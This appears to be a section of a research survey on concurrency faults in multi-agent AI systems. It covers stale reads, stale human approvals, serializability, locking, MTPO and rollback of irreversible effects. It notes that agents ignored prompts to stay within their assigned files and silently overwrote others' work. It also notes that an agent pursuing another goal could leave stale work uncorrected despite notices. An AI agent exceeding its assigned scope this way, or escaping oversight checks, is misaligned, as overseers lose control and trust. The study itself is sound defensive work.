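Running the agents one at a time could not have produced this result. If A goes first, B copies the repaired image. If B goes first, A finds four bad deployments and repairs all of them. The failure requires A to make its list before B creates the canary, and B to read the bad image before A repairs it.

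The case has the form of write skew, because A changed existing deployments while B created a new one. Lyu and colleagues note that the agents' writes never overlapped and that the fault was in what the agents read. Assigning different files to different agents, as Anthropic advises for its agent teams, therefore wouldn't have prevented the problem.

To find the fault, a monitor needs both transcripts, the order of the reads and writes, and the knowledge that the canary is supposed to match the live service. A's transcript alone shows a list, three mismatches and three repairs. B's transcript shows that B looked up an image and copied it, exactly as instructed, with no sign that the image was bad.

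Lyu and colleagues say that a stronger model would not have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. This is convincing for the steps in the table but less so for A's closing check, because the canary was on the list by then and a more thorough agent could have looked at its image. Even so, relying on an agent to notice a problem outside its assigned task would be unwise.

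The canary was one of ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues tested. When the agents ran without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended in an acceptable state. The researchers wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so this figure doesn't measure how common such conflicts are.

### TOCTOU-Bench and later tests

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is, by their account, the first study of check-to-use gaps in language-model agents. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and removed those about a different kind of attack and those with only one tool call. The remaining 66 make up their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench. Checking by hand, they found 56 tasks in which one call reads something and a later call depends on it not having changed. For example, an agent might check a calendar and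 then book a slot that someone else has since taken.

They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** A model rewrote each request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** GPT-4o labelled pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use, and a monitor halted the agent when such a pair came up. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14 per cent in the plans the agent actually made.
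- **Fusing tools.** The software ran two risky calls as a single operation. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Fusing two calls worked best by far, but it saves time by not letting the model think about the first result before the second call. It therefore suits only pairs in which the model doesn't need to judge the first result before making the second call.

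Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 per cent to 8 per cent with all three defences together. The 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14 per cent of 55 is about 8, and 8 is 12 per cent of 66. If so, the true share of vulnerable runs was much higher, both before and after the defences were added. The benchmark also counts opportunities for a race rather than actual harm.

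Later work is sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only two papers on this kind of fault, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues. The browser study is more informative because its agents ran while pages changed. It tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten failed whenever a value changed or a time limit expired between the check and the action. Seven also failed whenever the layout moved. The other three selected page elements by identity instead of screen position, so a shifted button didn't mislead them. Someone who controls a page could exploit these gaps, but ordinary adverts and price updates are enough to cause the fault.

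Their defence records changes to the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. They tried it on one agent that had previously failed in all 14 cases, and with the defence the agent failed in none. The time in which a change could go unnoticed fell from about 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds. A warning in the prompt to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, which fits the weak result for prompt rewriting in TOCTOU-Bench. An agent can't respond to a change that happens after its last look at the page, even if the prompt warns it to watch for changes.

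### Approvals that go stale

Human approval also has a check-to-use gap, between when a person reads an agent's request and when the action runs. If other agents change the facts that justified the approval during that gap, Peng calls it a stale approval. If relevant changes occur once a minute on average, a request that waits five minutes has a 99 per cent chance of running after the situation it described has changed.

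*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves an invoice payment, after which the company blocks the vendor. The invoice, amount and recipient have not changed, but the reviewer would no longer approve the payment. A harness that checks only whether the action matches the approval will still send the money.

Write skew can affect approvals too. Suppose a company has some data and a backup of it, and two agents are trying to free up storage.

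1. Agent A asks to delete the backup. The reviewer confirms that the original exists and approves.
2. Agent B asks to delete the original. The reviewer confirms that the backup exists and approves.
3. A deletes the backup.
4. B deletes the original.

Both approvals were correct when the reviewer gave them, and either deletion alone would have been safe, but together they destroy the data. A more careful reviewer doesn't help if neither request mentions the other. An audit that reviews the approvals one at a time will find that the reviewer checked the right fact both times.

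### Binding an approval to a version

One remedy is to make an approval valid only for a particular version of the data. If the version has changed by the time the action runs, the approval lapses and the agent has to ask again.

The result depends on which data each approval names. If each names only the version of the file to be deleted, both deletions go through, because neither changes the other file. To prevent this, each approval must also name the version of the other copy, since that copy is what makes the deletion safe. Then, when A deletes the backup, the backup's version changes and B's approval to delete the original lapses. *Beyond Approved Actions* allows for this by having the application list both the changes it permits and the state that must stay the same. Each approval works only once, so an agent can't reuse it for a second payment.

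*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) ties each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, the exact item approved and the version of the policy in force. A separate program holds the only credential for the action and checks the approval record before using it. This works well when an agent edits a code change after a person has approved it, because the edited change no longer matches the record. As described, though, the final check doesn't look at whether circumstances have changed since the approval, so both deletions in the backup example would pass. The evidence for the design comes from reconstructing past decisions in 271,035 recorded traces rather than from running it in a live approval system.

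Version checks also block many safe actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of operation on a real database, including deleting files and granting access. Some of the changes they introduced made the pending action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, did not. A check on the record's version stopped every unsafe action in the main test, but it also blocked the action in 80 per cent of the harmless cases. If a person has to approve each blocked action again, they will waste a lot of attention on safe ones.

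The harness, not the model, has to supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version the model wrote in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had been shown in 43.7 per cent of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the check passed.

The canary case needs an even wider check. B's information was still correct when it created the canary at 6.1 seconds, because A didn't repair geo until 8.2 seconds, so a version check on B's action would have passed. A's list was the stale one, so the check would have to cover the whole list, as well as any deployments created after A made it. The harness may not have a record of everything an agent has read. In one *S-Bus* workload, the system could observe only 26.1 per cent of reads.

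### Re-checking at execution

The harness can check whether the conditions that made the action safe still hold, rather than whether anything has changed. For instance, before B deletes the original, the harness checks again that the backup exists. In the main database test by Zheng and colleagues, this approach stopped every unsafe action and blocked no harmless ones.

However, it protects only against problems that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions left out, and all five got through in every trial. One was an approval that had expired before the agent used it. *Matoi* (2026), a design for deciding when an earlier approval is still valid, likewise requires that any changeable fact the action relies on be checked at the moment of commitment.

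The check and the action also have to be a single step. Zheng and colleagues ran trials in which another program made a change between a separate check and the write that followed. The change was harmless in nearly half of the trials, but unsafe writes still occurred in 45.5 per cent of all trials, the same rate as with no check. When changes came at random times, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent because the gap between check and write was short. A separate re-check therefore prevents most accidents, but it isn't enough where one failure would be a disaster or someone is deliberately trying to make a change during the gap.

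In the backup example, both agents could check, find the other copy, and then both delete. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one program deletes a file just as another starts to depend on it. They ran three versions of the deletion 100 times for each timing:

| Check before deletion | Unsafe deletions if the other program finished first | Unsafe deletions if the two overlapped |
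|---|---|---|
| File's own record only | 100% | 100% |
| Also looks for programs that depend on the file | 0% | 100% |
| Also makes both programs take turns | 0% | 0% |

The second version can still fail because the database can answer the query from a snapshot taken before the other program finished. A test that never overlapped the two programs would miss this. Only making the programs take turns, a simple form of locking, fixed the problem. This raised the typical time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

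This option is often unavailable when the action happens on someone else's server. *Matoi* includes a trial with GitHub, where the harness can check that an approval is still valid just before it sends a request, but it can't recall the request afterwards.

An agent also needs to be told why its action was blocked. When Zheng and colleagues told four small open models that a version had changed and gave them possibly outdated data, the models tried the same unsafe action again in 48.2 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 1.6 per cent when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

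### Checking pending actions together

Re-checking catches the second deletion only after a reviewer has approved it. An overseer can catch it earlier by keeping a list of approved actions that haven't run yet and testing each new request against that list. In the backup example, the rule is that at least one copy must survive. When B asks to delete the original, the overseer counts the backup as already deleted, finds that no copies would remain, and either refuses the request or shows the reviewer both requests together.

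The checker can't assume that every pending action will succeed. If one agent has approval to make a new backup and another asks to delete the old one, the deletion is safe only if the new backup gets made. Each rule has to hold whichever pending actions end up running. Ten pending actions have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million, before counting different orders. For many rules, though, the checker can test only the worst case. To make sure enough copies of data remain, it can count every pending deletion and ignore every pending backup. To enforce a budget, it can count all pending spending and ignore pending refunds.

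Peng applies this idea to budgets through reservations. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and a transfer of 1 credit goes to a reviewer. The system sets aside the last credit, so it immediately refuses a second transfer. In Peng's tests, re-checking at execution also kept spending within the limit, but competing transfers used up the budget while the reviewer was deciding, which made every pending approval useless. With reservations, every approved transfer went through.

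Reservations slowed other work under heavy load. In the largest test, with 64 teams, 12.4 per cent of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait for approval, compared with 18.0 per cent under re-checking. Peng attributes the slowdown to queueing and database overhead in the prototype. A reservation also ties up money for as long as the reviewer takes, so a forgotten request can block useful work until it expires.

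A joint rule can also stop the wrong action. In the canary case, the obvious rule is that the canary must use the same image as the live service. B satisfies this rule when it copies the bad image, and A violates it when it repairs geo. The checker would allow B's copy and block A's repair, although blocking the repair would at least reveal the canary. A rule against the bad image would have stopped B, but only if someone had specified in the checker which image was bad.

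Every change also has to go through the checker. Peng's guarantee doesn't cover an administrator's script that spends from the budget directly, and a checker that protects the last backup can't stop a person from deleting it by hand.

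## Serializability and concurrency control for agents

A joint check catches only the conflicts that someone has written a rule about. Database engineers have a broader standard, serializability, that needs no such rules. A run is serializable if its result matches the result of running the same tasks one at a time in some order. When two agents add 5 and 3 servers to a count of 10, either order gives 18, so the run that lost an update and left the count at 13 was not serializable.

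Lyu and colleagues apply the standard to agents as two requirements. Every shared object must end in the same state as in the one-at-a-time run, and every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that run. The agents can run in any order in that run, even one in which the last agent to start goes first. Techniques for enforcing this standard, or weaker ones, are called concurrency control.

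### The precedence graph

Twenty agents can run one after another in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so nobody can test a run by comparing it with each of them. The usual test is a precedence graph. It has one node for each agent's task, and an arrow from A to B whenever A has to come before B in any matching order. Three dependencies produce an arrow from A to B:

1. A writes a value and B reads it (a read-from dependency).
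2. A writes a value and B later overwrites it (a write-order dependency).
3. A reads a value and B later overwrites it (an antidependency). If B had gone first, A would have read B's value instead.

If the arrows form no cycle, the tasks have an order in which every arrow points forward, and the run is serializable in that order. This schedule passes, even though B starts before A has finished:

1. A reads the count, 10.
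2. A writes 15.
3. B reads 15.
4. A writes the new cost into a budget file.
5. B writes 18.

All three dependencies involve the count and point from A to B. B never touches the budget file. The result is therefore the same as if A had finished before B began.

The lost update, in which both agents read 10 before A wrote 15 and B wrote 13, is not serializable. Each agent read a value that the other later overwrote, so each would have to come before the other, which is a cycle. The canary case has a similar cycle across two objects.

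The test is slightly too strict. Suppose A reads a status page, B overwrites it, A overwrites it, and finally C overwrites it. A and B form a cycle, but the result is the same as running A, B and C in that order, because only C's version remains. A cycle is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

Agents that talk to each other also fail the test. If A writes a question that B reads, and B writes an answer that A reads, the arrows run both ways. Nearly every lead agent and its subagents fail for this reason, which is presumably why Lyu and colleagues limit their definition to peer agents with separate tasks. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) go further in *Tracking State Footprints*, arguing that serializability does not fit long, nested agent work at all. A less drastic option is to treat a lead and its subagents as one task when comparing them with other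 teams, and to control conflicts inside the team another way.

### Taking turns and dividing the files

The simplest way to get a serializable run is to run the agents one at a time. The only drawback is that this can take much longer than running them in parallel. In one test in *S-Bus*, 16 agents took 5.5 seconds in parallel and 99 seconds one at a time, but each agent wrote to its own document. Running in parallel saves less time when agents compete for the same objects.

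A compromise is to run tasks in parallel except where one depends on another, but it is difficult to know which ones do. Mraz and colleagues tested this approach on a change to the web framework Django. One agent removed an outdated argument from the core code, and then three others updated the packages that used it. The plan gave the order of the tasks but not what each would read and write. Two of the three agents edited the same test file, and one of them also wrote debugging code that relied on an attribute the first agent had deleted.

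Following the plan was about 40 per cent faster than running every task sequentially, but it broke the code. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. The new plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential run, at a similar cost. The 1.23 speedup leaves out the failed run, which the planner needed to find what to fix.

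Another approach is write partitioning, which assigns each agent its own files to change, as Anthropic advises for agent teams. This prevents lost updates as long as agents keep to their files, but the canary case showed that it does not prevent faults caused by stale reads. Someone must also know in advance what each agent will need to change. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a managing agent divided coding work among up to four others. Although 91.4 per cent of the tasks covered a single file, 21.7 per cent of first-round tasks overlapped with another agent's files, and half showed signs of depending on other tasks. With up to eight agents, the overlap rose to 35.1 per cent. When only a prompt told agents to stay within their files, they often ignored it and silently overwrote each other's work.

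### Separate copies merged later

With fork and merge, each agent works on its own copy of the files, and a person or program combines the copies at the end. Git does this well when two agents edit different lines. But it compares text, so it misses conflicts of meaning. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent finds no code that uses an argument, so it deletes the argument's definition. Another agent sees the definition and adds code that uses the argument. The edits are in different files and merge cleanly, but the combined program is broken.

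Tests after the merge may catch this, but by then both agents have built on incompatible assumptions. A language model can review the merge, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it has to infer each agent's reasons from the code alone. In many systems, agents also have no separate copy to work on. A team can copy a repository in seconds, but not a live cluster that is serving customers.

Results for fork and merge are mixed. Yang and colleagues cite tests of CAID, a coding system, in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3 per cent, agents sharing one copy 55.5, and a single agent 57.2. Liu and colleagues tested the same method on 16 Python projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found almost no benefit. On average, agents with separate copies passed 63.8 per cent of tests, agents sharing a copy and told to keep to their assigned files passed 65.4, and a single agent passed 66.4. Separate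 copies did worst on projects whose files depended heavily on each other, at 36.3 per cent against 59.5 for the single agent. Fork and merge probably works for loosely connected tasks and fails when agents need to know what the others are doing.

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, are data structures designed to avoid merge failures. They guarantee that every copy converges on the same contents, whatever order the changes arrive in. This suits a list that agents only add to. But as Yang and colleagues argue, copies can agree and still be wrong. If one agent writes that a project uses the PostgreSQL database and another writes that it uses DynamoDB, no automatic merge can make both statements true.

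### Two-phase locking

Two-phase locking makes agents wait for each other where their work overlaps. An agent takes a shared lock on an object before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Any number of agents can hold a shared lock on the same object, but an exclusive lock keeps out all other agents. An agent collects locks in the first phase and releases them in the second, and once it has begun to release locks it can't take any more. In the version that Lyu and colleagues use, an agent holds every lock until it commits.

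This rule makes the run serializable. If A must come before B because of some object, A released its lock on that object before B acquired a conflicting one. A therefore acquired its last lock before B acquired its last lock. In a cycle, A would have to acquire its last lock before it acquired that same lock, which is impossible.

Locks can also cause deadlock, in which agents wait for each other and none can continue. In the server example, both agents take shared locks and read 10. A then requests an exclusive lock and has to wait for B to release its shared lock, while B requests an exclusive lock and has to wait for A to do the same. The system has to pick one agent, undo its work and restart it. If it restarts B, A writes 15, and B then reads 15 and writes 18.

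Database transactions usually hold locks for milliseconds. An agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons, and everyone else who needs the locked object has to wait. Because agents read widely, they also start by locking far more than they will use. To prevent faults like the canary, an agent that lists the items in a cluster even has to block the creation of new items that would have appeared on the list.

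### Optimistic control

Optimistic control assumes that conflicts are rare and deals with them afterwards:

1. The agent works without locks, and the system records the version of everything it reads.
2. The agent's writes go into a private buffer, where nobody else can see them.
3. When the agent is ready to commit, the system checks whether anything it read has changed.
4. If nothing has, all the writes take effect together. Otherwise the system discards them, and the agent starts again.

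In the server example, both agents read 10 and A commits 15. B's check then fails, so B starts again, reads 15 and commits 18.

Under optimistic concurrency control, agents don't wait for each other, but each conflict discards a whole attempt. This barely matters for a database transaction, but an agent may lose several minutes of paid model work. The problem is worse when an agent reads many files, because a change to any of them forces a restart, even if the change is harmless. Zheng and colleagues found the same fault in version checks on approvals.

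Retries add up when many agents want the same object. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

1 − *p*^*k*.

*S-Bus* measured a failure rate of 85.6 per cent when 16 agents wrote to one item. At that rate, an agent has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts and needs 20 attempts to reach 95 per cent. Real conflicts come in bursts, which lowers these chances.

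The private buffer is also an obstacle, because an agent repairing a server has to see the effect of its first change before choosing the next, and a change held in the buffer doesn't affect the server.

### MTPO: a fixed order and one-way notices

Lyu and colleagues designed a method around something that database transactions lack. A language model can judge whether a change affects its plan, and if so it can repair only the affected part. Their system, CoAgent, sits between the agents and their tools and follows a protocol called MTPO, for Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order. It has four rules:

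1. Before the agents start, the system gives each one a rank. The final result must match a run in rank order, with rank 1 first.
2. A read returns the value left by agents of the same or lower rank. The system filters out anything that higher-ranked agents have written.
3. A write takes effect immediately on the real system. If a lower-ranked agent writes late, the system puts the writes in rank order. For example, if agent 2 has already added a line to a file when agent 1 adds one, the system removes agent 2's line, adds agent 1's, and then puts agent 2's back.
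4. If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the system sends the higher-ranked agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs its work if necessary. Notices never go from higher to lower rank.

A notice arrives before the agent's next step and can reopen a task the agent had finished. The system delays actions it can't undo, such as payments, until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

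Two agents may never finish if both are told about each other's changes, though this may seem fairer. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 16. Agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. If they ran one after the other, they would end with *x* = 8 and *y* = 4 if A went first, or *x* = 4 and *y* = 8 if B did. The table shows what happens when they run at the same time.

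| Stage | *x*, *y* with notices both ways | *x*, *y* with notices only from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| Both agents act on what they first read | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| After the first notices | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| After the second notices | 2, 2 | No further notices |
| After the third notices | 1, 1 | No further notices |

If both agents get notices, each correction makes the other agent's work out of date, so the numbers keep halving forever. This is a livelock, in which the agents stay busy without making progress. Under MTPO, A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. B learns that *x* is now 8 and changes *y* to 4. A gets no notice about *y*, so it stops. If A had read *y* only after B's first write, the filter would still have shown it 16.

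The result is serializable for the same reason. Once the agents have dealt with every notice, all the arrows in the precedence graph point from lower to higher rank, so they can't form a cycle. Until then, the live system may contain work that an agent is about to correct.

### Results on ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested MTPO on ten pairs of tasks, including the canary case. Five pairs came from a simulated office and five from incidents on a live cluster. They ran each method ten times on each pair. A trial counted as correct if its final state met conditions that would hold after running the two tasks one at a time, in both orders or in at least one. All the agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

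Without coordination, agents completed 13 per cent of trials correctly. Locking and optimistic control raised that share greatly, and MTPO came within about 5 percentage points of the share agents achieved by taking turns. The table compares speed and cost. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for.

| Method | Speed, relative to taking turns | Tokens, relative to taking turns | Deadlocks or aborts per trial |
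|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | None |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts |
| MTPO | 1.4× | 1.15× | None, by design |

MTPO kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work, while locking and optimistic control were hardly worth using. In the canary case, MTPO reached a correct result in 32.8 seconds. Running the agents in turn took 50.2 seconds, locking took 53.1 and optimistic control took 63.7.

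These pairs were built to conflict, and the older methods do much better when conflicts are less frequent. In Khan's tests, locking used at most 1.6 times as many tokens as no coordination with GPT-4o, and at most 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that checks reads at commit added about 8 per cent overhead on one workload and no clear overhead on the others. Some jobs need no concurrency control. On the easiest task Mraz and colleagues tried, uncoordinated agents finished up to 2.4 times as fast and still succeeded, because the instructions already spelled out the important dependencies.

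The comparison also used a harsh version of optimistic control, which discarded all the agent's work after a conflict without reporting what had changed. Rejecting a single write and explaining why would waste less work, and part of MTPO's advantage may come from repairing work in small pieces.

### The assumptions behind MTPO

MTPO's guarantee depends on an accurate list of what each tool call reads and writes, which Lyu and colleagues call its footprint. The system can't derive this list from the call, because one command to a cluster may set off a series of automatic changes that aren't specified in the command. Whoever builds a tool therefore has to declare its footprint, and if they leave something out, the system won't send a notice when that thing changes.

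Every action also has to go through one of these registered tools. An administrator who changes the cluster by hand, or an agent with ordinary shell access, bypasses the ranks, the filter and the notices. In CoAgent, a separate agent called the ToolSmith deals with the shell by turning commands into registered tools on request. Over 71 incident tasks, it built a library of 25 tools. Agents using the library solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain shell, and took less time, so the restriction need not make agents less capable. However, a language model declared the tools' footprints, so some may have been incomplete, and these results don't rule that out.

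The last assumption is that an agent responds correctly to a notice. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received the notice but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, which seems likely because they used a cheap model. But errors accumulate in larger jobs. If each of 20 conflicts had an independent 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 per cent.

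A more basic problem for oversight is that MTPO relies on an agent to fix its own work after notifying it that the work rests on an outdated value. An agent that is careless or pursuing some other goal can leave the work as it is. A lock or a version check blocks the write whatever the agent decides. Where one bad result would be serious, blocking may be worth the extra overhead.

### S-Bus, STORM and other designs

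S-Bus is a server that sits in front of shared documents and logs the version of each document an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save, S-Bus checks the other documents the agent fetched and rejects the save if any of them has changed. For example, if an agent is writing a migration script for PostgreSQL and a colleague switches the shared database plan to SQLite, S-Bus rejects the script, and the agent reads the new plan and tries again.

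This works well for the conflicts S-Bus can observe. In a test where four agents planned data systems together, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated document when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

The main question is how much S-Bus can observe. On one workload it could observe 26.1 per cent of reads, counting only documents that an agent requested in the same step that used them. Agents often reuse documents they fetched several steps earlier, and S-Bus keeps those earlier requests in its log, so Lyu and colleagues overstate the gap when they cite the other 74 per cent as invisible to such systems. Over the whole session, the log contained 99.8 per cent of the documents that agents reported using. Agents also report using documents that they didn't use, so *S-Bus* puts the true coverage at under 70 per cent, which still leaves a substantial share of reads unprotected.

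S-Bus can also make contradictions more common. When all the agents wrote to the same document, every trial ended with contradictions, compared with 85.6 per cent of trials without the check. The check saved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other. *S-Bus* recommends the system only for agents that each write to their own document, and assumes that they don't lie about what they have read.

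Liu and colleagues' STORM system applies a similar rule to code. All the agents share one copy of the files. STORM rejects an agent's write if any file that agent has read has since changed, then sends it the current version and a list of the changes. The agent keeps the rest of its work. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

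On the 16 Python projects, STORM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5 per cent of each project's tests, compared with 63.8 per cent for separate copies. With two other models, STORM also beat separate copies on this measure, but a single agent did slightly better than STORM. STORM still passed more tests in total with all three models, because it was strongest on the largest projects. As the number of agents grew from four to eight, the share of changes that passed review fell from 81.2 to 67.1 per cent.

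Some of this improvement probably comes from better planning. In a run that Liu and colleagues examine closely, the managing agent gave two connected files to the same worker and scheduled the tasks that depended on them for later. The reviews of those tasks produced no rejections, so the version check wasn't what kept them from clashing, though it may have encouraged the good planning.

STORM checks each write separately, so it doesn't make whole tasks serializable. Suppose agent A makes half of a change to a shared file, agent B reads the file and finishes its own work, and A then makes the other half. Every write passes, since nothing the writer had read was out of date at the time. But B has built on a half-finished change, which it would not have seen if the agents had run one after the other. The check also covers only files an agent has opened, so a new file can appear after an agent's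 search without triggering a rejection.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes choosing the method according to how subagents depend on each other. Subagents with unrelated tasks get exclusive use of their own resources. Those building something together work on separate branches and merge regularly. Those trying rival solutions get separate environments, and the system keeps the best result. This fits the evidence that no single method suits every workload. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6 per cent improvement over other agents, but that figure is for their whole system, so it is weak evidence of how well the choice of method works.

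### What a serializable run can still get wrong

It is tempting to conclude that a serializable run of well-behaved agents must be safe. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The run had the same result as some one-at-a-time run.
2. The order of that run was acceptable.
3. Each agent had authority for its actions when they took effect.
4. The tasks do no harm when agents carry them out in that order.

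Serializability supplies only the first.

Suppose one agent removes a contractor's access to a shared folder and another adds a salary file to it. Both orders are serializable, but the contractor can read the file only if it is added first. MTPO lets an overseer put the removal first by giving the agent that performs it the lower rank. Even so, writes take effect immediately, so the file may appear in the folder before access is removed. The final state will match the chosen order, but the contractor may already have read the file.

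An agent can lose its authority to act without any change to the data. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes an agent that prepares a software release with the approval of an owner, who then withdraws it. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a check on their versions passes and the release goes out. In a test with three models, agents tried to publish 12 changes after losing permission. A service that checked only the versions accepted all 12, while one that also checked current permission accepted none.

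A database can't detect changes in facts it doesn't hold. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies after checking the vendor's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is working, the stored copy doesn't change, and the order can still fit into a serializable history. He and Yu propose a stricter standard, cognitive serializability, which requires a single moment when everything the agent relied on is still valid, including evidence, policy and any permissions it saw. Their prototype stopped every fault they introduced and added about 3 milliseconds to each commit. It needs a complete record of what the agent relied on, and the issuer must keep the certificate valid, or report a change, until the order is final.

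Agents can cause harm even when their permissions are valid. Suppose one agent is allowed to copy customer records into a folder for a report, and another is allowed to publish the folder on a website. Running these tasks one after the other leaks the records, so a concurrent run with the same result is serializable, because the leak comes from combining the tasks regardless of timing.

### Judging agents one at a time

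Serializability makes an overseer's job much smaller. Two agents that take ten actions each can interleave those actions in 184,756 ways, and the same actions may work in most of these orders but fail in a few. If the run is serializable, the overseer can ignore the interleavings and consider each agent as if it had worked alone.

If a concurrent run is serializable, an overseer can check any rule about the shared state, such as "at least one copy of the data must survive", by checking each agent separately. The overseer has to show that each agent, working alone, keeps the rule whenever it starts from a state that satisfies it. If the initial state satisfies the rule, running the agents one after another in any order will then keep it satisfied. The concurrent run ends in the same state as one of those orders, so its final state also satisfies the rule.

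Two agents that each check for another copy of the data before deleting one are both safe when run alone. In a serializable run, the second agent would find only one copy left and stop, so the data would survive. The overseer doesn't have to foresee the clash between them, but must judge each agent from every acceptable starting state, including one in which the other copy is already gone. An agent that deletes a file without checking fails that test, even if a second copy existed when the overseer looked.

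The rule is guaranteed to hold only at the end of the run, and only for objects the system tracks. An email sent halfway through may describe a state that would not have occurred if the agents had run one at a time.

The precedence graph is also useful after a run that had no concurrency control. If the log records reads as well as writes, an overseer can draw the graph and look for cycles. The overseer can judge agents outside any cycle from their own transcripts, read in the order of the arrows. Agents in a cycle may have caused a fault that no single transcript shows, so the overseer has to read their transcripts together.

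## Partial rollback and effects that cannot be undone

An overseer who has found the faulty agents in a run still has to repair what they did. Restoring the whole system to its state before the run would also discard the other agents' good work, so the overseer usually wants a partial rollback, which removes some changes and keeps the rest. This is difficult when agents have built on each other's changes, and it can't undo effects that have left the system, such as a sent email.

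### Atomicity, rollback, compensation and idempotence

Atomicity means that a transaction either completes in full or has no effect. When a task fails partway, there are two ways to undo what it has already done. Rollback restores the earlier state, for example by putting back a saved copy of a file, so the system looks as if the action never happened. Compensation counteracts the old action with a new one, such as a refund for a payment, and both transfers remain on the bank statement.

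An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the number of servers to 5" is idempotent, but "add 3 servers" is not. Idempotence matters when an agent repeats an action because it doesn't know whether the earlier attempt worked.

### Four classes of effect

Effects fall into four classes, according to what an overseer can do about them:

- **Restorable:** the system can put back exactly what was there before, as with an edit to a private file that has a saved copy.
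- **Compensable:** a further action leads to an acceptable state at a known cost, as with a booking that has a cancellation fee.
- **Delayable:** nothing can take the effect back once it happens, but it can wait until someone is sure about it, as with an email in an outbox.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can take the effect back, and it has already happened or cannot wait.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar scale. It omits the class for delayable effects and adds one for actions that change nothing and one for effects that are hard to repair, for instance because the repair needs a person. It treats an effect as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so a backup, which meets only the first condition, is not enough.

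Many effects don't fit neatly into one class:

| Effect | Class | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| An email | Delayable until it goes out, then irreversible | A correction doesn't erase what the reader learned |
| A payment | Usually compensable | A refund needs the recipient or the bank to cooperate |
| A deleted backup | Restorable if another copy exists | A fresh backup of live data doesn't bring back older versions |
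| A leaked key | Irreversible | Replacing the key prevents further use, but not what someone has already done with it |
| A file change that another agent has read | Restorable in the file | The other agent may have acted on it |

Even reading can have an irreversible effect. If an agent puts a secret in the address of a web page it fetches, the page's owner receives the secret.

The class of an effect can also change during a run. Deleting a file is restorable while a backup exists and irreversible once another agent has deleted the backup. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a task's reversibility as a structural property, determined by its tools and known before the task begins. This works for planning but is incomplete when other agents share the tools. Waghmare and Sufi found, for example, that Git's standard command for undoing a commit restored everything they measured in the ordinary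 case, but lost the record of a merge when one was in progress.

Irreversible tools are common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 tool servers and classed 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 that change anything. The labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. Where he disagreed, he mostly rated the tools as harder to undo. Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8 per cent is a share of calls rather than tools, and agents call some tools far more often than others.

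### When undo destroys later work

Restoring a saved copy, the most obvious form of rollback, removes every change made after the copy, including other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edits to four text files after a second writer had changed a different paragraph in each. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A cautious method, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, kept both changes. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's.

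When the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. This is the right outcome, because no program can determine from the text alone what that line should contain.

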